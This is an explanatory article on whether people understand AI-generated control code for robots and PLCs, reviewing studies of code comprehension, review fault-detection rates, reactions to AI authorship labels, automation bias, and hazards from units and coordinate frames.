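# Do people understand the AI-generated code they run on physical machines?

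## How code moves a machine, and what it means to understand it

Control code is software that reads sensors and commands motors, valves, grippers or other moving parts in machines such as robot arms, drones, conveyors and presses. For decades, mostly specialists wrote it. Large language models, the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT, can now write it from a description in plain words. The operator, the person who decides to run the code on a machine, does not need to know how to program.

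This raises the questions of whether people can tell, before or while the machine moves, that the code they are running will do something unsafe, and whether AI helps widen the gap between the code people run and the code they understand. Few researchers have tested either question on people with a real machine in front of them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on ordinary software, and judging how far it applies to machines requires knowing how a line of control code produces a movement.

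### From a line of text to a moving arm

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic arrangement in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller works out a command from the measurement and a target value. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, carries out the command and so changes the equipment and material that the code acts on, which engineers call the plant. The loop is closed if the sensor's next reading feeds into the next command, and open if the commands follow fixed settings whatever the plant does.

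Here is one instruction for a robot arm. It follows the rules in Universal Robots' *Script Directory*, the manual for that company's programming language, and uses the manual's default speed and acceleration:

`movej([1.57,-1.2,1.3,-1.6,-1.57,0], a=1.4, v=1.05, t=0)`

The six numbers in square brackets are target angles for the arm's six joints, in radians (1.57 radians is a right angle). The letter a stands for acceleration and v for speed, here about 60 degrees a second. The controller plans a movement that speeds up, holds a steady speed and slows down. Its duration is the distance divided by the speed, plus the speed divided by the acceleration, so a quarter turn of the leading joint takes 1.57/1.05 + 1.05/1.4, or about 2.2 seconds. During that time the controller sends the arm a new command every 0.002 seconds, about 1,100 in all. Motors turn the joints, encoders measure how far they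 have turned, and the program moves on to its next line once the arm has finished moving.

Much about this movement can't be read from the line alone. If someone changes t from 0 to 1, the controller ignores the written speed and acceleration and makes the quarter turn in one second, at an average speed 1.5 times the v still written in the line. With t at 0, the gripper moves at 0.84 metres a second when the arm holds it 0.8 metres from the turning joint, and at half that speed when it is 0.4 metres away. The path depends on where the arm starts, and the acceleration ramps depend partly on a controller setting outside the program (Universal Robots, *Motion Version*). The line also doesn't show whether a table, a fixture or a person is in the way. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) lists this dependence on the surroundings among the things that set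 robot programs apart from other programs.

### The repeating cycle of a PLC

A robot program reads roughly like a recipe, one step after another. Most factory equipment instead runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly runs its whole program from top to bottom in passes called scans. In each scan, the controller takes a snapshot of its inputs, runs the program on that snapshot, and writes the results to its outputs. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a paper on proving PLC programs correct, puts the typical scan at 1 to 100 milliseconds. In the loop that *K-ESBMC* (2026) describes, the inputs stay fixed while the program computes, and the plant changes before the next scan. A belt running at half a metre a second moves five centimetres during a 100-millisecond scan. The read, compute and write order is a very common convention, but *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) notes that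 the international standard for PLC languages does not define how a scan reads its inputs and writes its outputs.

Suppose a conveyor's program contains these two lines:

`IF Start AND GuardClosed THEN Motor := TRUE; END_IF;`

`IF Stop THEN Motor := FALSE; END_IF;`

When someone closes the guard and presses the start button, the next scan switches the motor on. The motor keeps running after the button is released because the variable Motor keeps its value from scan to scan until some line changes it. The lines are therefore rules that the controller applies many times a second, rather than steps it runs once, and their effect depends on the values left by earlier scans.

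In robot programs too, the order of events can differ slightly from the order of the code. *On reverse-engineering the KUKA Robot Language* (2010) describes a feature called the advance run, in which the controller plans movements before the program reaches them so that the arm can blend one movement into the next without stopping.

### What counts as unsafe

Safety has to be judged by what the machine physically does, because a program can run without an error message and still drive an arm into someone, while a crash may leave the machine harmlessly still. A machine behaves unsafely when it collides with something, moves faster or pushes harder than the people and things around it can take, traps a hand, or makes a movement when its interlock (the condition that must hold before that movement) is not met. Near misses also count, as when a robot dog nearly hit a table.

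This matches how safety regulators sort accidents. Occupational Health & Safety (2018), a trade magazine, reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists types of robot accident that include impacts from unpredicted movements or program changes, and crushing, where an arm traps a limb against other equipment. OSHA's *Robotics* describes a worker who entered a robot's working range to do maintenance and was pinned against a steel safety pole. Citing studies from Sweden and Japan, OSHA says that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing, setup and repair rather than normal operation. It points out that the programmer or operator may be within the robot's reach at these times. The first run of newly generated code is a test, so it carries the same risk.

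Software tests catch some errors, but they don't show whether anyone understands the code. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 301 PLC programming tasks and compared AI-written programs with reference programs after every scan. Across eight language models and four methods of generating code, 84% of the programs compiled (the software that turns them into machine instructions accepted them) and 72% behaved like the reference. One task was to shift four stored bits along by one place. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the four assignments in the wrong order, so the new value reached all four places at once. The program compiled, ran to the end and finished with the right outputs, but it was wrong for two scans in between. On a machine, the wrong valve could be open during those scans. Chen and colleagues state that even a pass shows only agreement on the supplied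 test runs and does not establish physical safety.

### Author, reviewer and operator

Getting a machine to move with code involves three jobs. An author writes the code, a reviewer reads it to find problems before anyone uses it, and an operator decides to run it. In a large firm these may be three people, but even long before AI, one person could do all three jobs. An older OSHA technical manual describes how most robots were programmed. A trained operator steered the arm through its task at slow speed with a handheld control, and the robot then repeated the task. Whoever ran such a program had already watched the arm go through it. People who wrote robot programs as text, by contrast, had to know a programming language, often a different one for each make of robot, and subjects such as kinematics, the geometry of how joints move a gripper, according to Ajaykumar and colleagues.

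A person can run generated code without either kind of knowledge. They can ask for a program, glance at it and press start. This makes them its author, reviewer and operator, though they have not written a line or moved the arm.

People usually get such code in one of two ways. With a chat assistant, the person describes the task, copies the answer into the machine's software, and tells the assistant if it doesn't work. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), researchers used prompts alone to get the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write and change programs in RAPID, ABB's language for industrial robots. With a coding agent, the model writes, runs and corrects the code over many steps, and the person sees much less of the process.

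Manufacturers of factory equipment now sell agents of this sort. Siemens' *How industrial AI is reshaping automation engineering* advertises one that writes PLC code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors, so "engineers are reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". This is a vendor's description of its own product. Siemens has made the agent available to more than 600,000 users of its engineering software, though that figure doesn't show how many use it. In November 2026 the company extended the agent to control systems for chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants. Bosch Rexroth intends its own agent to write PLC code and configure machine axes, according to *Bosch Rexroth* (2026), an article on the German engineering site ingenieur.de.

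A person's review of AI-generated code can be limited to checking its results. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), a language model wrote robot programs and corrected them using simulation feedback, without anyone editing the code line by line. A person started the tasks, chose when to run the corrected versions, and confirmed the results from tool outputs and screenshots.

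### Four levels of understanding

Whether such a person understands the code depends on what "understand" means. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) adopts a definition of program comprehension as the "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", judged against the task at hand. By this definition, a person can understand the code well enough to add a feature as a programmer, but not well enough to decide as an operator whether to stand next to the belt.

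In the conveyor example, a person may be able to say what a line of the program does, such as that the first line switches the motor on if someone presses start while the guard is closed. They may also be able to explain the program's purpose, which is to start and stop the belt and to keep it from starting with the guard open. Both answers are correct, and someone who gives them will feel, with some justification, that the program is clear.

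It is harder to predict what the machine will do if a colleague opens the guard while the belt is running. The belt keeps running unless a separate safety circuit cuts the power, because the guard appears only in the line that switches the motor on, and in the program only the stop button switches it off. Without that circuit, the colleague is reaching towards a moving belt even though nothing in the program has malfunctioned.

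Knowing when the program will fail is harder still, because the person has to think of the situations unprompted, such as an open guard, a guard switch stuck in the closed position, or a broken wire that keeps the stop signal from arriving. This takes a mental model, which is a picture of how the program works that a person can run forward in their head. The model has to include the physical machine too, because the code doesn't specify things like how far the belt coasts after the motor stops.

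An operator's decision depends on the last two abilities, predicting what will happen and knowing what can go wrong. But a chat assistant will paraphrase every line and state the code's purpose on request, so an operator can now gain the easier kinds of understanding without the two that matter for safety.

### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers set people tasks and score them. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) catalogued these tasks, and *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) updated the counts to March 2026. People answered questions about the code in 37 studies, worked out a program's output in 30, summarized the code in 25, and looked for a bug in nine. Only one study had them judge whether the code was correct, which is roughly the task an operator faces.

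Of the 111 kinds of question that Arvan and colleagues collected, 30 concern only the program's text, such as how many loops it contains, and can be answered without knowing what the program does. To see which measures of understanding to trust, the researchers had five senior engineers rank eight short Java programs by difficulty and gave 44 students tasks on the same programs. The time students needed to predict an output followed the experts' ranking closely, with a correlation of 0.86. Accuracy on questions about the text had a correlation of −0.37, which if anything points the wrong way. With only eight programs, most of the weaker correlations could be chance. The ranking also concerns how hard a program is, not whether a given reader has understood it. The researchers deliberately chose self-contained programs that need no outside context or stored state, whereas control code relies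 heavily on both. The outputs in these studies are also returned values, not physical results such as the position of an arm.

Asking people to explain code tests whether they understand its purpose. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) does not count this as an objective measure, because someone has to judge the answer. A fair grader would give full marks to a summary of the conveyor program that never mentions the open guard.

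According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), researchers most often report how long people take to reach a correct answer and typically leave out how long they take to reach a wrong one. The time data therefore omit people who are quick and mistaken, who are the most worrying group for safety.

Fault finding comes closest to testing whether a person knows when a program will fail. Oertel and colleagues put four mutations (small deliberate faults, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one) into programs that participants had just produced, then recorded how many they found and how fast. The test is easy to score, and the task is the same for everyone. But when participants found faults in code they had written themselves, they attributed 59% of those finds to remembering the original, so the test partly measures memory, as the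 researchers acknowledge. Participants also knew there were faults to find, whereas an operator with a new program doesn't know this and has to decide whether to look.

Asking people to rate their own understanding is the easiest way to measure it, and the ratings are somewhat informative. In the same experiment, a rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault found. But people can only take into account the gaps they have noticed, so an operator who never thought of the open guard has no reason to give a low rating.

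## How many faults people find when they review code

An operator who has doubts about a program can read it before running it. Engineers call this code review, and software companies have used it since at least the 1970s to catch faults. Researchers have measured how well it works by giving people programs with known faults and counting how many of the faults they find. A trained programmer reading alone finds about half of them.

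### How people read unfamiliar code

These lines come, slightly shortened, from a file that Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave software engineers to review:

`def celsius_to_kelvin(celsius, interval=False):`

`if interval: return celsius`

`return celsius + 273.15 if not interval else celsius`

One way to read the code is to trace an input, such as 20 degrees, through it line by line. Interval is false by default, so the program skips the second line, and the third line gives 293.15. Tracing is slow, and it gives a definite answer only for the inputs the reader picked.

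People also guess what code does from its names and comments, which can mislead. The name celsius_to_kelvin suggests a function that adds 273.15, and a reader who sees that number may check no further. But a comment in the original file describes this function as a conversion to Fahrenheit.

Careful readers test their guesses against the code. The second line is correct, though it looks odd because it returns the number unchanged in a function that adds 273.15. An interval here is a difference between two temperatures, and a difference of five degrees Celsius is also five kelvins. The last line checks `interval` a second time, which is unnecessary but harmless.

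Most of the engineers in the experiment said they read a file from top to bottom, following each function call as they reached it. This works well for code that runs once, but in a PLC program it covers only one scan and can miss faults that depend on values kept from earlier scans. Someone who traces the conveyor program with the guard closed and the start button pressed gets the right answer and has no particular reason to trace it again with the guard open.

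The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that even careful reading recovers only part of what the author knew. In Naur's view, programmers build a theory of their program as they write it. They know which parts of the world the program deals with, why each piece of code has the form it has, and what would have to change if the world changed. The code and its documentation contain only some of this knowledge.

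One of Naur's cases was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production, with each installation adapted to its own sensors. Programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults mostly from what they already knew. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had documentation and guidance from the producer, yet regularly had problems that the first group easily solved. Naur argued from a couple of cases and measured nothing, but the same problem is easy to see in a very small program. The two lines of the conveyor program look the same whether the programmer relied on a separate safety circuit to deal with an open guard or forgot about it.

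A reviewer can ask a human author which it was. A language model will also give a reason if asked, but the operator can't tell from the answer whether the safety circuit exists.

### The share of faults that readers find

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports an experiment on how many faults people find in code. The participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals who wrote ground software for satellites at NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained a total of 34 faults, some made by the original programmers and others planted. For example, a program that was supposed to print lines of at most 30 characters allowed 31, and a plotting program ignored every point with a negative vertical coordinate.

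Each participant worked on three programs and used a different method on each. For code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with a written specification. For functional testing, they didn't see the code and ran the program on inputs they chose from the specification. For structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once, then compared the results with the specification.

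Code readers found 54% of the faults on average, functional testers about 55% and structural testers 41%. The professionals found the most faults by reading, 16 percentage points more than the average of the other two methods. The students found no more by reading than by functional testing.

An operator looking at generated code would probably find less than 54% of the faults. The participants were programmers trained in the method, they knew they were looking for faults, they had a specification, and they spent 3.3 hours on a typical session. Their task was harder than usual in one way, because the code had no comments. The specification probably helped a great deal with faults of omission, where the programmer has left something out. Readers found about 56% of these, a slightly higher percentage than for faults in lines that were present. The conveyor's missing guard check is a fault of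 omission. A reader whose specification requires the belt to stop when the guard opens can notice that the check is missing, but an operator whose only specification is a prompt that never mentioned the guard has no such requirement to check the code against.

Code reading was weaker on control faults, where the program takes the wrong path, such as adding a record when it should have reported that the record didn't exist. Code readers found 43% of these faults, and functional testers found about two thirds. This is discouraging for code that controls physical machines, because a control fault may cause a movement that shouldn't have happened.

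People can also miss faults when they run a program. When the testers' own runs made a fault visible in the output, they reported it only 70% of the time. They could study the printed output for as long as they liked, while an operator watching a robot arm gets a couple of seconds.

Individual results also varied widely. Some participants found every fault in a program and some found none, and for code readers the standard deviation was 29 percentage points. Each program held only six to twelve faults, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 20 points, even among equally skilled readers facing equally difficult faults. The rest of the variation must come from differences between the readers and between the programs. Years of professional work correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of faults found, although the most expert professionals did find more than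 the others.

Across all three methods, the professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found 50%. Code readers' estimates correlated most strongly with their results, at 0.79, while functional testers' estimates had no relation to theirs. The high correlation means that code readers who thought they had done better usually had, but all of them could still have been too optimistic. This matters because an operator deciding whether to start a machine needs to know how many faults are left.

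Teams can find more faults than this. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections used at IBM, in which about four people with set roles first study the material alone and then meet. One of them paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch, while the others ask questions. Fagan reported that people find far more errors during the meeting than while preparing alone.

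At the insurer Aetna, teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code of a 4,439-statement business program. The two inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, or 82% of the 46 per thousand that were ever found. Unit tests found the rest, and no more errors appeared in the acceptance test or in six months of use. This is much better than Basili and Selby's 54%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The Aetna figure covers two rounds of group inspection and leaves out errors that nobody noticed, whereas Basili and Selby started from a list of known faults. Fagan was describing one program at a company that was trying out the method, not a controlled experiment.

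### Reading speed

Guidance on code review usually includes a maximum reading speed. For operating-system code, Fagan's figures were 125 lines an hour when people prepared alone and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. He added that most teams find fewer errors after about two hours and need a break.

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) provides the best evidence for a limit. It analysed two data sets, covering 371 and 246 programs, from developers who followed a strict personal routine that included reviewing their own work. Developers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. Reading speed still made a difference after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability, so the result isn't just due to better programmers being more careful. However, these developers had written the code themselves,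 so they already had what Naur called the theory of the program.

An article on CMCrossroads, a website about software development, gives a looser limit of 500 lines an hour. It advises reviewers to review about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. The advice draws on a study by a company that sells code-review software, so it calls for some caution.

Other data cast doubt on a single safe speed. The Aetna inspections found 82% of errors even though the code meetings covered 539 statements an hour, over three times the rate for operating-system code. Basili and Selby found no relation between the time people spent and the number of faults they found. However, people in that experiment set their own pace, and someone may take a long time because they are thorough or because they are confused.

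*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) compared NASA inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages an hour with inspections that didn't. Up to 1994, the inspections within the recommended range found 15.6 defects on average, against 7.4 for the rest. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The recommendation came from NASA data of the early 1990s, so we would expect it to fit the older records. Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Nobody assigned the speeds at random, so teams may have slowed down for documents that were full of problems.

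These results suggest that people find fewer faults when they read code quickly, but may still miss many when they read slowly. At 200 lines an hour, a 300-line robot program takes an hour and a half to review. An operator who skims it in five minutes is reading at 3,600 lines an hour, far above any of these limits. Control code may well need a speed at the slow end, because the reader has to keep track of stored values and the machine as well as the text, but none of these studies tested that.

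### What reviewers look for in everyday work

The participants in Basili and Selby's experiment were only looking for faults, but everyday code review is broader. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and categorized hundreds of their review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected.

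*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) examined how code changes during review. Of more than 30 open-source projects that said they reviewed code, the researchers found only two that reviewed every change. They compared the code in those two projects before and after review and classified over 1,400 changes. About a quarter of the changes altered what the program does (19% and 25% in two samples from one project, and 31% in the other project). The other three quarters made the code easier to read and maintain, for example by correcting comments or renaming things. Khojah and colleagues give 15% as the 2014 study's share of functional changes, but that figure comes from earlier research on student reviews.

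These figures show how reviewers spend their effort. They don't show that reviewers find a quarter of the faults, because Beller and colleagues counted changes, and nobody knows how many faults stayed in the code. Better names and comments help a team that will maintain software for years, but they do very little for a person who is about to run a generated program on a machine. Somebody with years of practice at ordinary review may bring the wrong habits to checking such a program.

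### What a second reviewer adds

If one reader finds half of the faults, a second could find more. How many more depends on whether both readers miss the same faults.

Suppose two reviewers each find 54% of the faults, as Basili and Selby's code readers did, and miss the other 46%. If one reviewer missing a fault makes the other no more or less likely to miss it, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.21. Together they would find about 79% of the faults.

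But some faults are harder for everyone to find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding any given easy fault and an 18% chance of finding any given hard one, and that half of the faults are easy and half are hard. Each reviewer still finds 54% on average. The chance that both miss an easy fault is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. For a hard fault it is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. The average over all faults is 0.34, so the pair finds 66% of them instead of 79%.

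| Number of reviewers | Faults found if misses are independent | Faults found if half are hard for everyone | Share of the hard faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 18% |
| 2 | 79% | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 90% | 72% | 45% |

Adding a third reviewer raises the share of faults found to 90% if reviewers miss faults independently of one another, but if they tend to miss the same faults, three reviewers still miss more than half of the hard ones.

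The open guard on the conveyor is probably a hard fault in this sense. The program has no code for the guard opening while the belt is running, so every reviewer who reads only the code can miss the fault for the same reason. A second programmer may therefore add little. A maintenance technician who regularly reaches into that conveyor might think of it at once, even if they can't read code well. If the second reviewer is the same AI model that wrote the program, it may miss whatever it left out the first time.

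Research on human teams is consistent with quickly diminishing returns from adding reviewers. Beller and colleagues cite one study in which two was the best number of reviewers, and several others in which meetings didn't help people find more defects. The finding about meetings conflicts with Fagan's account and suggests that much of a team's advantage may come from several people reading the code separately.

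An operator who works alone with a chat assistant is in the first row of the table, where the average is 54%. But a reader one standard deviation below the average in Basili and Selby's experiment found only about 25% of the faults.

### Whether people read code differently when an AI wrote it

All the results so far concern code that people wrote. Reviewers might trust AI-written code less and read it more carefully, or trust it more and hardly read it.

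Khojah and colleagues tested this by asking 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with seven years of experience on average, to review four Python files of about 77 lines each. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an AI tool they had made up. In fact, people had written all of the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects. Each of the seven passages, which were 2 to 25 lines long, appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in how people read the same passage had to come from the label rather than the code.

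An eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest that a person is reading line by line and long ones that they are skimming, so the researchers used jump length to measure how thorough a review was.

People looked longer at code passages labelled as AI-generated. The effect was negligible for short, simple code and grew with complexity. On one 6-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15. On the 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The label's estimated effect on the length of their eye jumps was close to zero. Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but judging by jump length, they had only reviewed it for longer.

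The researchers planted faults in all four files, including wrong variables and wrong function calls, but only to make the task realistic. They told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not analyse which faults people caught. The experiment therefore does not show whether, or how much, the extra seconds helped people find faults.

The longer looks may have helped. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. Jump length is also a rather narrow measure of thoroughness, since it doesn't capture stopping to think hard about a line or reading it twice in the same way. However, the label slowed participants only on some passages. They had at most ten minutes for each file, so they went through at least 460 lines an hour, more than twice the 200 that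 Kemerer and Paulk recommend.

The label may also have drawn people's eyes for reasons unrelated to AI, because it came with coloured highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used that prompt in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Others read it first to learn what the code was for. An operator who wrote the prompt can also reasonably check the code against it, but this can't reveal a hazard that the prompt left out.

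Twenty of the 32 people said they used the same criteria for all of the code. The other twelve differed by how much they trusted AI. Those who distrusted it concentrated on whether the logic was right, while those who trusted it more expected the logic to be sound and looked at style and consistency instead. One engineer with eight years of experience would "take a glance to see if it is doing something absolutely stupid" and otherwise rely on the test cases. That may be sensible for a web application with a good set of tests, but when someone runs new code on a robot without a simulator, the first test happens when the robot moves.

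Earlier eye-tracking studies also found that where people look depends on who they think wrote the code. According to Khojah and colleagues, Bertram and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers who believed a change came from a machine spent less of their attention on the code and more on its tests. The length of their eye jumps didn't change either. Tang and colleagues (2024) watched developers check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those who knew the code was AI-generated searched more and moved their eyes more often between the code and its comments. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) mentions another experiment in which Huang and colleagues used medical imaging and eye tracking, and found that reviewers' behaviour varied with whether they thought the author was a man, a woman or a machine.

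It is hard to estimate a detection rate from these studies. They show fairly consistently that programmers notice an AI label and react to it, but not that the reaction makes up for whatever is different about code that an AI really did write. Khojah and colleagues could not have tested that, because none of their code was AI-generated. Their participants were all professionals who worked with Python and reviewed code regularly, whereas a machine operator who can't read code has no line-by-line strategy to adjust.

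### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for people's tendency to accept a machine's output and check less for themselves. The computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis applies the idea to code in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). According to research he cites from several other fields, automation leads people to make errors of commission, in which they accept wrong suggestions, and errors of omission, in which they fail to notice problems the automation didn't raise. In the conveyor example, running a program with a wrong motor speed because the AI suggested it would be an error of commission. Failing to ask about the guard because the AI never mentioned it would be an error of omission.

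Spinellis also argues that AI removes a safeguard from programming. A person who writes a change without AI has to understand the existing code first. If they don't, the change won't work, and they find out that they haven't understood. Someone who reviews an AI's change that has already passed its tests gets no such signal, and can approve it while sincerely but mistakenly believing that they understand it.

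People are not good at noticing when they don't understand something. Spinellis points to experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believed they understood everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers far better than they did. Decades before AI could write code, the professionals who overestimated how many faults they had found made a similar mistake.

Spinellis also argues that faults in generated code tend to look plausible, because a language model builds code from likely continuations of the text before it. A human programmer's mistake often looks wrong to a second person who thinks about the problem differently. If this is right, a larger share of the faults in generated code would be hard to find, and adding reviewers would help less than it does with human code. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Spinellis offers no measurements for it. The research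 on automation bias that the article cites also comes from other kinds of work, so the size of the effect in code review is unknown.

People in the labelling experiment spent more time on code they thought came from an AI, but this doesn't rule out automation bias, because time is only one part of checking code. One participant, a test manager with six years of experience, trusted AI-generated code more than human code and expected people to make more of the logical errors. This reviewer spent longer on the files labelled as AI-generated, but looked for quality problems instead of logical errors. Someone who reviewed the conveyor program this way could spend a long time on it, improve the variable names, and still miss the problem with the guard.

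## Why unsafe behaviour can be invisible in control code

A reader can miss the danger in the conveyor program because no line mentions an open guard. A reader can also miss a danger when every necessary line is there, because whether the lines are safe depends on facts outside the code, such as the unit a sensor uses, the point a position is measured from, how fast a gripper closes, or what stands next to the machine.

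### Physical units

Suppose these lines are meant to stop a robot arm when a person comes near:

`distance = sensor.read()`

`if distance < 50: arm.stop()`

If the sensor reports centimetres, the arm stops when the person is half a metre away. If it reports millimetres, the arm doesn't stop until the person is five centimetres away. At the earlier example's speed of 0.84 metres a second, it covers that distance in 0.06 seconds. If the sensor reports metres, the arm stops whenever anything is within 50 metres, and the operator notices at once that something is wrong. The code is identical in all three cases. Most programming languages store 50 without a unit, so none of the cases produces an error message, and the dangerous millimetre case looks normal until somebody comes close.

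Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, tested how well programmers can work out units from code. They recruited 71 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person first had to identify the units of two variables in an entry test. The main test used 20 snippets of real robot code, 4 to 57 lines long, from randomly chosen open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software for robots. The researchers kept only functions that combined several units or used compound ones such as metres per second. They highlighted one variable in each snippet, and participants chose its unit from a menu of 21 options, including "no units" and "other".

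Without help, participants chose the right unit 51% of the time (71 of 138 answers). A correct answer took 136 seconds on average. At these rates, someone who checked 20 variables would take about 45 minutes and get about half of them wrong.

The participants' explanations suggest where they went wrong. Of the 71 unaided answers that relied on variable names alone, only 36 were right. When people also worked through the arithmetic, 20 of 25 were right, and when they used a comment, 11 of 14 were. These groups aren't strictly comparable because different snippets offered different clues. In one snippet, the code multiplied a speed by a time step. One participant reasoned correctly that metres per second times seconds gives metres, while another thought the seconds would cancel and the metres would be squared. Another 19 wrong answers came from people who thought the number had no unit.

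A good name helped people more than a simple unit did. For two variables that held plain angles in radians, 10 of 12 unaided answers were wrong. But everyone recognised a quaternion, a set of four numbers that describes an orientation, in a variable that got its value from a function called `convertPlanarPhi2Quaternion`.

An operator could do better or worse than the participants. The researchers pointed participants to the variable that mattered, whereas an operator has to realise that a unit might be wrong. But participants saw only one function and couldn't look up the sensor's manual. The menu also included metres but not centimetres or millimetres, so the experiment mostly tested whether people knew what kind of quantity a number was. In the sensor example, the name `distance` already makes that clear, and the only danger is getting the scale wrong.

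Three quarters of the participants (53 of 71) had less than a year of experience with robots or embedded systems, which are computers built into other devices. They were right 53% of the time, and the 15 people with one to five years of experience were right 45% of the time. Only three people had more than five years, and chance could easily explain all of these differences. The experiment provides no evidence that specialists do better, though they might well. Ore and colleagues expect that programmers would do better with training, or with code they had written themselves.

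For some questions, participants saw a suggested unit and a warning that it might be wrong. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to 28%. Of the 98 wrong answers after a wrong suggestion, 30 repeated the suggestion. On these figures, suggestions do more good than harm only if at least about half are correct.

An operator who asks a chat assistant for a variable's unit also gets a single suggestion. A current model is probably right well over half the time, so asking should help on average. But a wrong answer could have a worse effect than in the experiment. The researchers drew their wrong suggestions at random from a list that included degrees Celsius and a unit of illumination, so some must have been easy to reject. A language model is more likely to make a plausible mistake, such as confusing millimetres with centimetres.

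A follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, tested 97 developers on 20 snippets of robot code. Accuracy was again 51%, and a correct answer again took about two minutes. Showing three suggestions instead of one kept the benefit without the harm, perhaps because people had to think about which suggestion fit instead of just accepting the only one.

One remedy is to write the unit into the variable's name (`distance_mm`) or a type annotation, which is a label that states what kind of value a variable holds. Automatic unit checkers can use such labels, but a label only improves a person's understanding if the person takes it in. Two eye-tracking experiments from 2026 tested whether people do.

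Flint, Dyer and Sharif (2026), in *Do Developers Read Type Information?*, recruited 26 people, mostly undergraduates, and got usable data from 22. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked as they summarized programs and looked for bugs in TypeScript, a language used mainly for websites. The code sometimes had type annotations and sometimes didn't. Participants didn't look at lines more often when those lines had annotations. They picked out the line that needed fixing in 9 of 44 attempts with annotations and 12 of 44 without, which is no real difference. Most still said that annotations helped them understand code. An eye tracker can miss a quick glance, so they may have taken in more than the recordings show.

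The other experiment, reported in *Eye-Tracking Insights into the Effects of Type Annotations and Identifier Naming* (Alznauer, Peitek and colleagues, 2026), asked students to predict the output of short Python programs. These students did look at the annotations, but they took slightly longer to understand programs that had them (67 seconds against 61) and were no more accurate. In interviews, 91% said that annotations were helpful in general. One annotation accidentally labelled a list of text as a list of whole numbers, and only one participant noticed.

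Unit labels could easily help more than the annotations in these two experiments, which mostly told readers things they could work out from the code, such as whether a value was a number or a piece of text. A unit label supplies a fact that may appear nowhere else in the program. But almost nobody noticed a wrong label in a short program, so people could also overlook a wrong unit. When a language model writes the program, it also writes the labels, so a name like `distance_cm` can make a guess about the sensor's units look like a fact.

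### Coordinate frames

Three numbers specify a position in space only if we know the starting point and the three directions they are measured along. Engineers call this starting point and these directions a coordinate frame. Cameras, wheels and other parts of a robot each have their own frame, as do the room and the place where the robot started. According to *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021), even a simple off-the-shelf robot may have up to 81 frames.

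These two lines are meant to move an arm to a bolt:

`x, y, z = camera.locate("bolt")`

`arm.move_to(x, y, z)`

By ROS convention, camera image coordinates are measured right, down and forward, while robot body coordinates are measured forward, left and up. Suppose a camera at the robot's base faces forward and sees a bolt 0.6 metres ahead, 0.1 metres to the right and 0.2 metres below. The camera reports the bolt at (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), but in the robot's coordinates it is at (0.6, −0.1, −0.2). If the code doesn't convert between them, the arm moves to a point 0.1 metres forward, 0.2 metres to the left and 0.6 metres up, about a metre from the bolt, where a person keeping well clear of the bolt may be standing.

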